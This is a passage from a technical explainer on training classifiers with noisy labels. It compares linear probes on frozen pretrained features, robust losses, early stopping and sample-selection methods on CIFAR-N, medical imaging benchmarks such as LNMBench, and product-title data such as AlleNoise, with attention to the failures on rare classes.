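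2. Fit a linear classifier to the features and the recorded labels, as if every label were correct.

The pretrained network's weights are frozen, so wrong labels cannot damage the features. A linear classifier on frozen features, often called a linear probe, also has far fewer weights than a deep network and is less able to memorise individual labels. The developer has little to tune beyond the penalty on large weights, which Zhu's group tuned by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

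### Relative signal strength

The theory behind the recipe starts from a measure of how much the recorded labels reveal about one input. Let c(j) be the probability that the input's true class is j, and r(j) the probability that its recorded label is j. The relative signal strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

[highest r − r(j)] / [highest c − c(j)]

where 0/0 counts as infinite. The numerator is the lead of the most likely label over class j, and the denominator is the lead of the most likely true class over class j.

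Suppose the true probabilities for three classes are 0, 1 and 0, and the noisy label probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3 for the first class, infinite for the second and (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0) = 0.5 for the third. The relative signal strength is the smallest ratio, 0.3. The true class is still the most likely label, but it leads the next class by 0.3 instead of 1.

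If the most likely label differs from the most likely true class, the relative signal strength is zero. In the eye matrix, a photograph that certainly shows a healthy eye has a strength of 0.95, and one that certainly shows moderate or worse disease has 0.74. A photograph that certainly shows mild disease has a strength of zero because its most likely label is "none".

### Bounds on the excess error

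The excess error of a classifier is its error rate on true labels minus that of the best possible classifier. Suppose the relative signal strength exceeds κ for all but a share ε of inputs. (This ε is unrelated to the contamination fraction in Huber's model.) Zhu and colleagues prove that for any training method that uses n noisy labels and nothing else, there is a problem of this kind on which its average excess error is at least

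(K − 1)/K × ε + constant × (1/κ) × √(1/n)

They also prove an upper limit for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. Its average excess error is at most

ε + constant × (1/κ) × √(V/n)

apart from logarithmic factors. V measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers, and for linear classifiers it grows with the number of weights. The two bounds nearly match, so in the worst case no method can do much better than ignoring the noise.

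The last term in each bound shrinks as the training set grows, although halving κ quadruples the number of examples needed. The term with ε never shrinks. To see why, suppose that graders at two hospitals label every photograph that has one faint spot as "none", but the spots are dust at one hospital and microaneurysms at the other. The recorded data are identical, so any method would train the same classifier at both hospitals and be wrong at one of them. With K possible true classes, the best guarantee comes from guessing at random, which is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K.

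If all mild cases had the label probabilities in the eye matrix, ε would be 6.9%, their share of the photographs. With unlimited data, a classifier that ignored the noise would misclassify every patient with mild disease, though its excess error would be only 6.9%. Even with unlimited data, no method could guarantee an excess error below 4.6% on every problem with the same ε.

The lower bound applies only to methods with no information beyond the noisy labels. Specialists' grades on a few hundred photographs would distinguish the two hospitals, and forward correction with a matrix based on them can recover the mild class. A correct assumption about the noise can also help. So although ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case, it may not be the best choice for a particular dataset.

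The upper bound assumes that the family of classifiers includes the best one for the recorded labels, which is doubtful for a linear classifier on poor features. It also applies to the classifier with the fewest errors, whereas the recipe minimises cross-entropy. For a large network trained from scratch, V is so large that the bound is little use, which fits the evidence that such networks memorise wrong labels.

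### When noise leaves the best classifier unchanged

Immunity, described earlier for symmetric noise, holds whenever each input's most likely label is also its most likely true class. ε can then be zero. Zhu and colleagues give exact conditions for two situations.

If the classes are perfectly separable, meaning each input has only one possible true class, the label noise can be ignored as long as the true class remains the most likely label for every input. The noise may depend on the example and favour some wrong classes over others. With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong.

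Label noise must be symmetric to guarantee immunity for every distribution of inputs and true classes. The noise rate may vary between inputs, but for each input all wrong classes must be equally likely and the rate must stay below (K − 1)/K. Earlier work had shown that symmetric noise is sufficient, and Zhu's group showed that it is also necessary.

In the two-class matrix from the previous section, 10% of healthy eyes and 30% of diseased eyes get the wrong label. Both classes usually get the correct label, so the noise is harmless if every photograph is clearly healthy or clearly diseased. But when a photograph's chance of disease is between 50% and 67%, its most likely label is "healthy", although disease is more likely. Mostly correct labels are therefore not enough when the diagnosis is uncertain even to specialists.

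To test the theory, Zhu's group trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with symmetric noise. Average accuracy was 99.0% with correct labels, 98.0% with half of them wrong and 91.3% with 80% wrong. It fell to 9.1% with 90% wrong, the threshold the theory predicted. Training lasted only ten epochs, which probably prevented the memorisation that Baygorrea and Gomes saw after 200.

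### Results on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

The main practical test used the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, and compared the result with the best entries on the datasets' public leaderboard in May 2024. ProMix, the strongest entry, tries to identify correctly labelled examples and make the most of them. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

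| Method | CIFAR-10N Aggregate | CIFAR-10N Random 1 | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.65 | 97.39 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| DivideMix | 95.01 | 95.16 | 92.56 | 71.13 |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.69 | 98.80 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| Linear classifier, features learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels | 91.78 | 91.66 | 87.84 | 57.95 |
| Linear classifier, ImageNet features | 89.18 | 88.63 | 85.32 | 62.89 |
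| Linear classifier, raw pixels | 40.73 | 40.41 | 38.43 | 16.61 |

The linear classifier with DINOv2 features beat ProMix by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N but lost to it by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10N Worst. The comparison is unequal because DINOv2 learned from hundreds of millions of other images. The same linear classifier did worse than DivideMix on every label set when it used either of the two weaker sets of learned features, so the lead on CIFAR-100N comes from the features and is not evidence that ignoring noise is better than handling it.

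Zhu's group ran a fairer test by comparing several robust methods with cross-entropy on the same DINOv2 features, so that only the treatment of the noise varied. On CIFAR-10N Worst, the robust sigmoid loss reached 96.66%, almost a point above cross-entropy and slightly above ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, plain cross-entropy was best, and early-learning regularisation came close with 82.75%. With strong features and plenty of data, handling the noise improved accuracy by at most about a point.

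The remaining label errors still lowered accuracy. With correct labels, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 92.85% on CIFAR-100, so the human errors reduced accuracy by almost ten points. On CIFAR-10, correct labels gave 99.25%. Symmetric noise of 40% lowered this by only 0.15 points, but the human errors in the Worst set, at almost the same rate, lowered it by 3.5 points. Artificial instance-dependent noise lowered it further, to 93.4% at a noise rate of 40% and 74.7% at 50%.

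Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of the images in the Worst set. They compared a linear classifier trained on correct labels with one trained on the noisy labels and treated the classifiers' predictions as the true probabilities. The estimate is consistent with the loss of 3.5 points but is not independent evidence, because both figures depend on how often the same kinds of classifier disagree.

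### Fine-tuning the pretrained model

With correct labels, developers usually get higher accuracy by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole pretrained network on the new task. Fine-tuning also gives the network a chance to memorise wrong labels. Zhu's group compared the two approaches on a smaller version of DINOv2, starting the fine-tuning from the fitted linear classifier:

| Training labels | Frozen features | Fine-tuned network |
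|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 96.1 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | 94.4 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 91.1 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-100, correct | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 72.5 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning lost its advantage at a noise rate of just 9%, though not for every network. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gained almost three points from fine-tuning on the Aggregate labels, presumably because its features had more room for improvement.

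Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a d-by-k weight matrix, a correction of small rank r has only about r(d + k) trainable parameters. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that such a correction cannot memorise every possible set of labels once the number of examples exceeds a constant times r(d + k − r). For a 768-by-768 matrix and r = 8, r(d + k − r) is about 12,000. The theorem limits how much random noise LoRA can memorise, but LoRA may still learn a consistent labelling mistake, because that takes little capacity.

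Newer pretrained models are not necessarily more robust to label noise when fine-tuned. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, added artificial label noise to 15,000 chest X-rays and fine-tuned three versions of the same network, pretrained with DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2, or ordinary ImageNet training. With the original labels, DINOv3 had the highest area under the ROC curve, at 90.3%, compared with 89.0% for DINOv2 and 86.4% for ImageNet training. At 40% noise, DINOv3 fell to 77.9% and came last, while ImageNet training fell only to 80.7%.

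Some recent methods use pretrained models and also explicitly account for the noise. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first train with ordinary cross-entropy. They recommend a linear classifier for this step when the pretrained model is large. They count how often the prediction for each example differs from its label across epochs, and use the counts to weight the examples in a second round of training. On average, accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with earlier methods on artificial noise and 0.7 points higher on real noise.

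### Linear classifiers can also memorise labels

A linear classifier resists memorising wrong labels only if it has enough examples for its number of weights, or a strong enough penalty on those weights. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the usual number. Their largest set of features came from EfficientNet-B0, which gives 1,280 numbers per image, so the classifier had 12,800 weights. With the software's default penalty, accuracy fell from 88.8% with correct labels to 49.0% with 40% symmetric noise.

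A stronger penalty recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose its strength, trained on the other 4,000 with 40% label noise and reached 85.9% accuracy. Principal component analysis, which kept only the 60 or so directions in which the features vary most, worked almost as well. The first 40 directions held about 99% of the differences between the class averages, so the classifier had mainly been using the remaining directions to fit wrong labels.

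This result is consistent with the CIFAR-N experiments, in which Zhu's group had 50,000 examples and tuned the penalty. But a developer who ignores the label noise and keeps the default penalty may get a very poor classifier. If the held-out labels are noisy too, the earlier caveats about tuning robust losses also apply to tuning the penalty.

### Medical images and other specialised data

Medical images are a harder test than CIFAR, whose animals and vehicles are common in the images that general vision models learn from. *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification* (2024) starts from the observation that linear classifiers on frozen features are robust to noisy medical labels, but uses these classifiers only as a first filter to select examples for training small additional modules.

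Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, adapted this approach to frozen features and compared it with ignoring the noise. They used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions and 17,092 microscope images of blood cells, each with eight classes. The skin data are very unbalanced, with 12,875 photographs of ordinary moles and 239 of dermatofibroma, a benign growth. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the separate classes, with DINOv2 features and artificial noise at a rate of 40%:

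| Training method | Skin, original labels | Skin, symmetric | Skin, class-dependent | Blood, original labels | Blood, symmetric | Blood, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, noise ignored | 62.2 | 40.9 | 48.1 | – | – | – |
| Two-layer network, noise ignored | 68.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 98.5 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4 | 55.6 | 53.3 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
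| Filtering by agreement | 66.0 | 51.9 | 56.7 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 94.6 |
| Co-teaching | 63.2 | 50.5 | 35.1 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 94.1 |

Filtering by agreement keeps an example only if a classifier's prediction matches its label. A linear classifier filters examples for a two-layer network, which then filters examples for a final one.

Ignoring the noise hurt performance on both datasets. On the blood cells, early-learning regularisation scored 14 points higher than the network that ignored class-dependent noise. That network had about 200,000 weights, compared with about 6,000 for a linear classifier on the same features, so it could memorise far more. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation on the skin data, where the linear classifier lost 21 points under symmetric noise.

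Class imbalance probably contributed to that loss. If 40% of labels change at random to one of the seven other classes, about 700 moles are labelled "dermatofibroma", while only about 140 true cases keep that label. With mislabelled photographs from the other classes included, about nine in ten photographs labelled "dermatofibroma" show something else. The immunity theorem still holds for the overall error rate, but Li and Wang gave rare classes more weight in training and measured balanced accuracy, which the theorem does not cover.

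Handling the noise can also make a classifier worse. Under class-dependent noise on the skin data, Co-teaching had an overall accuracy of 68% but recognised none of the photographs in three rare classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer. The small-loss rule had discarded too many of the rare examples. Li and Wang conclude that the rule fails on frozen features, but their measurements are less clear-cut. When they selected equal numbers of examples by loss and by agreement, 95% of those selected by low loss had correct labels under symmetric noise, compared with 82% of those selected by agreement. Under class-dependent noise, the figures were 82% and 79%.

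Features pretrained on medical images did no better on the skin data. With features from BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions, the network that ignored class-dependent noise scored 51.8%, slightly less than with DINOv2. A larger model did not make up for unsuitable features either. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested a frozen version of DINOv3 with seven billion parameters on seven collections of chest X-rays. The area under its ROC curve was about three to seven points lower than that of the best fine-tuned network, even though the fine-tuned networks had fewer than 90 million parameters.

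In those X-ray experiments, sharper images helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on fine boundaries. So a general model's frozen features may well miss the tiny microaneurysms of mild retinopathy.

The recipe is still a useful baseline because the pretrained network processes each image only once, and fitting a linear classifier on the features takes little compute. A developer can fit one classifier with cross-entropy and another with a robust loss on the same features, tune the penalty for each, and compare their accuracy on each class using regraded examples. If the two are about equal and both do well on the rare classes, a more elaborate method may not be worth the effort. If both do badly even when trained on correct labels, the features are the problem, and the developer needs a better pretrained model or fine-tuning with protection against the noise.

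## How the methods perform on labels that people really got wrong

Researchers usually test these methods by changing some of the labels in a clean dataset. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain mistakes that human labelers made, but their classes are equally large and their images show everyday objects. On medical images and product listings, where some classes are rare and errors are systematic, many of the methods do no better than ordinary training, and some do much worse.

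### Ten methods on seven medical datasets

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues released LNMBench, a benchmark for label noise in medical images. They trained a ResNet-50 with plain cross-entropy and with ten other methods:

- T-Revision and VolMinNet, which estimate the transition matrix
- symmetric cross-entropy, and CDR, which picks out the weights that matter for fitting correct labels and updates the others differently
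- Co-teaching and its relatives Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR, which select examples with two networks
- DISC and DivideMix, which also relabel examples

Four of the seven datasets have artificial label noise: PathMNIST (tissue from colorectal cancer slides), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (organs in CT scans). The other three, two sets of eye photographs and one of chest X-rays, had doubtful labels from the start.

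The artificial noise is symmetric or instance-dependent, at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. For instance-dependent noise, a network trained on the correctly labelled test images predicts a plausible wrong class for each training image. Each image's chance of receiving a wrong label is drawn at random, so hard images are no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones, whereas human graders probably make more mistakes on hard images.

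Every method failed at the 90% noise rate, which is close to hopeless. PathMNIST has nine classes, so if every replacement label is wrong, the true class keeps 10% of the labels and each of the eight wrong classes gets 11.25%.

Ma's group measured accuracy in three ways. The "best" figure is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and the "last" figure is the average over the final five epochs. The "selected" figure is the test accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on a validation set with labels as noisy as the training labels. These figures can differ widely. With 50% symmetric noise on PathMNIST, cross-entropy's best accuracy was 93.8%, its selected accuracy was 93.0% and its last accuracy was 52.3%.

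This table gives accuracy on PathMNIST at the selected epoch, in per cent:

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Instance-dependent 20% | Instance-dependent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 76.3 |
| VolMinNet | 96.0 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 72.2 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 90.4 |
| CDR | 91.6 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 81.7 |
| Co-teaching | 89.6 | 87.7 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
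| DISC | 88.7 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 84.1 |
| DivideMix | 93.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 88.4 |

Under 50% symmetric noise, cross-entropy with a well-chosen stopping point beat Co-teaching, DISC and DivideMix. Under 50% instance-dependent noise, symmetric cross-entropy and Co-teaching beat cross-entropy by 13 to 14 points. But by the last epoch, symmetric cross-entropy had fallen to 56.2%, while Co-teaching was at 86.5%. Co-teaching and DISC come first in LNMBench's overall ranking partly because that ranking uses the last five epochs.

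### Choosing a stopping point without clean labels

Nobody can know the best epoch in practice, because finding it requires true labels for the test images and a check after every epoch. Usually the only validation set available is a noisy one, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025). The best epoch's score is also partly luck, because it is the highest of many measurements.

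Under symmetric noise, accuracy on noisy labels rises and falls with true accuracy. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) proved that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every dataset and every set of classifiers. In its decision tree example, 42% of labels changed to one particular other class, and the tree depth with the highest accuracy on noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best.

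Neural networks did much better than the theory guarantees. Toner and Storkey tried six losses on ten noisy datasets. In 93% of the combinations of loss and dataset, early stopping with noisy validation labels matched or beat early stopping with clean ones, allowing for the spread between runs. On handwritten digits with symmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 88.4% accuracy when stopped using noisy labels, 88.3% when stopped using clean labels and 34.2% without early stopping.

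Early stopping sometimes lowered accuracy. With class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, it did so for all six losses, by up to ten points. Accuracy also fell when the validation labels were clean, so noise in those labels was not the cause. The rule ended training after ten epochs without improvement, which was probably too soon. A developer can avoid this by training to the end and keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, as in LNMBench.

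Noisy stopping works only if the most frequent label for each kind of input is the right one. In Toner and Storkey's experiments, noisy and clean stopping gave different results as soon as the noise rate was high enough to break this condition. In the eye matrix from the first section, the most frequent label for mild disease is wrong. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) describes a similar failure in weak supervision, where automatic sources such as keyword rules supply the labels. Every method tested outperformed those labels when the model was chosen with a clean validation set. When the validation labels came from the same automatic sources, the methods barely outperformed the automatic labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

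Small validation sets are also a problem. One of the eye datasets in LNMBench has only 400 validation images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 points. On the chest X-rays, cross-entropy scored 43.1% at its best epoch and 37.1% at the end, but 34.3% at the selected epoch.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposed Label Wave, a method that needs no validation set and so leaves every example available for training. Label Wave tracks how much the network's predictions on the training set change during training. The changes are typically smallest just before the network starts to fit many wrong labels, so Label Wave stops training at that point.

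### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

DRTiD contains 3,100 eye photographs from community screening, 1,600 of them for training. Community health workers supplied the noisy grades, and a consensus of experts supplied the true ones. Kaggle DR+ is a re-annotated version of a collection of 88,702 photographs, but Ma and colleagues say it lacks the ground-truth labels needed for a closer analysis.

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so the software made some of the errors. Eight radiologists labelled the test images. Ma's group counted all uncertain findings as negative in training but counted uncertain but likely findings as positive in testing, which may have lowered every score.

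The next table gives accuracy in per cent at the selected and last epochs. The bottom two rows are modified methods, explained below.

| Method | DRTiD, selected | DRTiD, last | Kaggle DR+, selected | Kaggle DR+, last | CheXpert, selected | CheXpert, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.4 | 46.4 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| T-Revision | 53.6 | 40.2 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 35.8 | 33.6 |
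| VolMinNet | 47.7 | 47.5 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 55.1 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 52.6 | 50.8 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 36.9 | 38.3 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| Co-teaching+ | 45.2 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 27.3 | 19.7 |
| CoDis | 42.6 | 41.8 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 36.0 | 34.3 |
| JoCoR | 44.3 | 41.3 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| DISC | 44.3 | 45.2 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 33.6 | 31.4 |
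| DivideMix | 52.7 | 41.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 | 33.6 | 21.2 |
| DISC, modified | 58.2 | 57.2 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 41.2 | 40.7 |
| DivideMix, modified | 57.0 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 38.2 | 35.0 |

Six of the original ten methods select examples: the four from Co-teaching to JoCoR, plus DISC and DivideMix. At the last epoch, they did worse than cross-entropy in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is Co-teaching+ on DRTiD, where its lead of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,100 test images. Symmetric cross-entropy and CDR did best, beating cross-entropy at the last epoch on all three datasets.

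The paper's text and tables do not always agree. According to the text, only symmetric cross-entropy beat cross-entropy at the last epoch on DRTiD, but the table shows that VolMinNet, CDR and Co-teaching+ did too. A few other entries cannot be right. For DivideMix on blood cells with 50% noise, for example, the paper gives a higher score at the selected epoch (90.5%) than at the best epoch (85.0%). Small differences in these tables therefore deserve little weight.

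Symmetric cross-entropy loses much of its advantage over cross-entropy when training with cross-entropy stops at the selected epoch. On DRTiD, cross-entropy then scores 59.4%, higher than any of the ten methods at either the selected or the last epoch.

The worst failures don't show up in overall accuracy. On DRTiD, DISC had the highest accuracy of the methods examined on healthy eyes but near-zero accuracy on every grade of disease, so a screening programme that used it would miss almost every patient with the disease. Co-teaching did about as well as cross-entropy on the first three grades but recognised none of the patients with severe or proliferative disease, who most need treatment.

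### Why sample selection drops rare classes

For example, about two thirds of the skin lesion images in DermaMNIST show ordinary moles, while dermatofibroma and vascular lesions are rare. With 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled mole images, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of the two rare classes. Its accuracy on both classes was zero.

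The failure has four steps:

1. Early in training, the network has seen few examples of the rare class and gives that class a low probability. Even correctly labelled examples then have a high loss.
2. The small-loss rule applies one cut-off to all classes. In a batch of 128 images with a noise rate of 20%, it drops the 26 with the highest losses. A class that makes up 1% of the data has about one image in the batch, and that image is likely to be among the 26.
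3. The network no longer trains on the rare class, so nothing pushes up that class's probability.
4. The loss on the rare images stays high, and the rule drops them again in the next epoch.

In the two rare skin classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset, so a better estimate of the noise rate would not help separate the two by loss.

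DISC gives each image its own threshold, but it too lost every correctly labelled dermatofibroma. Ma and colleagues suggest that the network fits wrong labels early on, which lowers its confidence in correct ones. DISC's relabelling did help the majority class, moles. Nearly all of them ended up with the right label, including those it had first rejected, and DISC classified moles more accurately than any other method.

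Ma's group then tested whether class imbalance was the cause. They removed images from PathMNIST until the rarest class had a hundredth as many as the most common one. On the original data with 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching and DISC beat cross-entropy in every class. On the reduced data, they still had higher overall accuracy than cross-entropy but did worse on the rare classes. CDR, which discards no images, beat cross-entropy in every class on both versions.

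Their remedy, MedSSL, consists of the three changes to DISC and DivideMix mentioned earlier. It uses softened labels instead of the early penalty on confident predictions, which delays learning of rare classes. It also adds the second term of symmetric cross-entropy as regularisation and bases each class's selection threshold on the logarithm of the class size. The formula in the paper assigns the threshold meant for common classes to the rarest one, so the code is worth checking before implementing the method.

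These changes raised DISC's last-epoch accuracy by 9 to 14 points on the three real datasets. The modified DISC had the highest last-epoch accuracy on each, but only by 0.2 to 1.2 points over the best unmodified method. On DRTiD, it was still slightly worse than cross-entropy at the selected epoch. The modified DivideMix remained behind cross-entropy at the last epoch on Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert. Ma's group calls the improvements marginal. The gains are in overall accuracy, which does not show whether the methods regained accuracy on the severe cases.

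*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) also uses a separate threshold for each class. Its method, Jo-SNC, estimates how likely each example is to be clean and sets each class's threshold to a running average of the estimates for that class. A rare class whose examples all get low estimates therefore has a lower threshold.

### Wrong labels from damaged images

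Real errors are hard to study because nobody can vary their cause. CILN, a benchmark that Islam and colleagues released in June 2026, damages images before classifiers label them, so the cause of the errors is known. The training label is one classifier's answer, picked at random. For CIFAR-10, they used four classifiers and 15 kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The benchmark also includes digits and census records, for a total of 90 settings.

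Total variation distance measures how much the labels differ from the human votes in CIFAR-10H. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Mild frost gave a distance of 0.13 and moderate snow 0.23. At similar noise rates, PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which weak classifiers label undamaged images, gave 0.18 and 0.30.

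This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. People label nearly all undamaged CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the distance mostly reflects how many labels are wrong and depends little on whether people make those mistakes. The noise rates for frost and snow were 10% and 19%, only slightly below the distances. By the same reasoning, the distance of 0.74 for PL-IDN at a noise rate of 48% is implausibly high if both figures describe the same images. Islam's group also acknowledge that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label badly damaged images.

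The benchmark is more useful for comparing methods. In these results, every network trained on undamaged images and only the labels came from damaged ones:

| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Weak classifiers | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
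| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Weak classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |

Co-teaching is the best of the three methods up to a noise rate of about 20%. Near 50%, it still leads when weak classifiers make the errors, but falls 16 points behind ordinary training when the errors come from low contrast or Gaussian noise. DivideMix is last at low noise rates too. It reaches 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10N Aggregate, where 9% of labels are wrong, so its low scores here are probably due more to the training set-up than to the method.

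Severe image damage makes many different objects look like the same thing. With moderate Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images showed frogs. A network soon learns that "frog" is a common answer, so wrong "frog" labels get a low loss and the small-loss rule keeps them.

Islam's group also argue that a wrong label is easy to fit because it matches the damaged image. That cannot explain the figures in the table, since those networks were never given the damaged images. It may explain part of Co-teaching's fall from 42.8% to 22.1% when the group trained on the low-contrast images.

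### Product titles, clothing and web photographs

Text gives the clearest comparison between real and artificial errors. Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024), in *AlleNoise*, collected 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category, and staff or customers later identified the right one. The same titles can therefore carry correct labels, the sellers' errors or artificial errors at the same rate. Rączkowska's group fine-tuned a language model on each version and measured accuracy against the correct categories:

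| Method | Correct labels | Symmetric noise | Noise between neighbouring categories | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.9 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 74.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 63.7 |
| Generalised Jensen–Shannon loss | 74.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 63.6 |
| Co-teaching | 74.9 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Self-paced learning | 74.9 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 59.1 |

Cross-entropy lost 3 points under symmetric noise and 11 points under the sellers' errors. None of the nine alternatives recovered more than 0.02 of those 11 points. Self-paced learning, which skips the examples with the highest losses, beat cross-entropy under symmetric noise but was 4.6 points worse under the sellers' errors.

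Sellers often make the same errors, such as listing safety shoes as ankle boots or all-season tyres as summer tyres. In many categories, more than half of the products that belong there carry another label, as with mild retinopathy. On held-out products that sellers had misplaced, the model repeated the seller's mistake in up to 70% of cases, compared with close to zero under symmetric noise. The model had never seen these products, but it had learned the sellers' habits. Rączkowska and colleagues call this memorisation, though methods that stop a network from memorising single examples do not prevent it.

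Labels written by language models may cause similar trouble. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, had GPT-4o-mini label the items in ten networks of linked items, such as books, and compared its mistakes with random ones at the same rate. The model's mistakes lowered a classifier's accuracy more than random ones did in nine of the ten networks. On a network of history books, accuracy was 83.2% with correct labels, 82.4% with 32% of labels wrong at random, and 66.5% with the same share wrong because of the language model's mistakes. For instance, the model labelled an introduction to Islam "Middle East" instead of "World".

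Clothing1M has errors in about 38.5% of its labels, according to *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026). It includes 14,000 validation images with checked labels, and published scores depend heavily on whether a method trains on checked images. DivideMix reaches about 74.5% accuracy without training on them. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports 80.2% with extra clean data, compared with 69.2% for cross-entropy. Patrini's group had already reached 80.4% in 2016, also using checked images. The highest scores have not improved in ten years, although the newer method may have needed fewer checked images.

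The results are more encouraging on WebVision, where about 20% of the 2.4 million labels are wrong. On the 50 classes usually used, which contain about 66,000 images, Hu and Ma's best loss function beat cross-entropy by almost seven points, compared with about two on Clothing1M.

### Where the methods help

The gains are largest when many labels are wrong and the errors are scattered across classes. In Hu and Ma's measurements on CIFAR-10, active negative loss beat cross-entropy by 1.4 points with correct labels, 15 with 20% symmetric noise, 29 with 40% and 42 with 60%. Under class-dependent noise, its lead was never more than 8 points. In the Jo-SNC experiments on CIFAR-100, sample selection raised accuracy from 35.1% to 65.5% at 20% symmetric noise and from 17.0% to 59.9% at 50%. Both comparisons use cross-entropy's accuracy near the end of training, so early stopping alone would have closed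 part of the gap.

Comparisons at the selected epoch are fairer, and the methods still help in some of them. With 50% instance-dependent noise in LNMBench, Co-teaching beat cross-entropy by about 14 points on both the blood cells and the CT scans. These datasets are unbalanced too, so imbalance alone does not make sample selection fail. On the skin lesions at the same noise rate, Co-teaching, DISC and DivideMix all scored within about two points of cross-entropy. DivideMix's 66.8% accuracy there is about what a classifier would get by labelling every image as a mole.

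Poor tuning may explain some of the failures on medical images. Ma and colleagues kept the optimiser and learning rate recommended in each method's original paper. Most of those papers tuned their settings on small photographs such as CIFAR, which has 50,000 training images, whereas DRTiD has 1,600 large ones. Co-teaching and related methods also need the noise rate, which is rarely known for real data. A few changes improved DISC by 9 to 14 points, which suggests that the original versions were far from their best.

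Tuning is a less convincing explanation for the results on AlleNoise, because Rączkowska and colleagues tuned every method on that dataset. However, they chose the settings with the highest accuracy on correctly labelled validation examples, which doesn't measure how well a method resists the sellers' mistakes. A criterion that measured this might have favoured stronger corrections, but it would have required the true categories of the misplaced products, which a developer with only noisy labels does not have.

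## Limiting the influence of outliers without discarding rare cases

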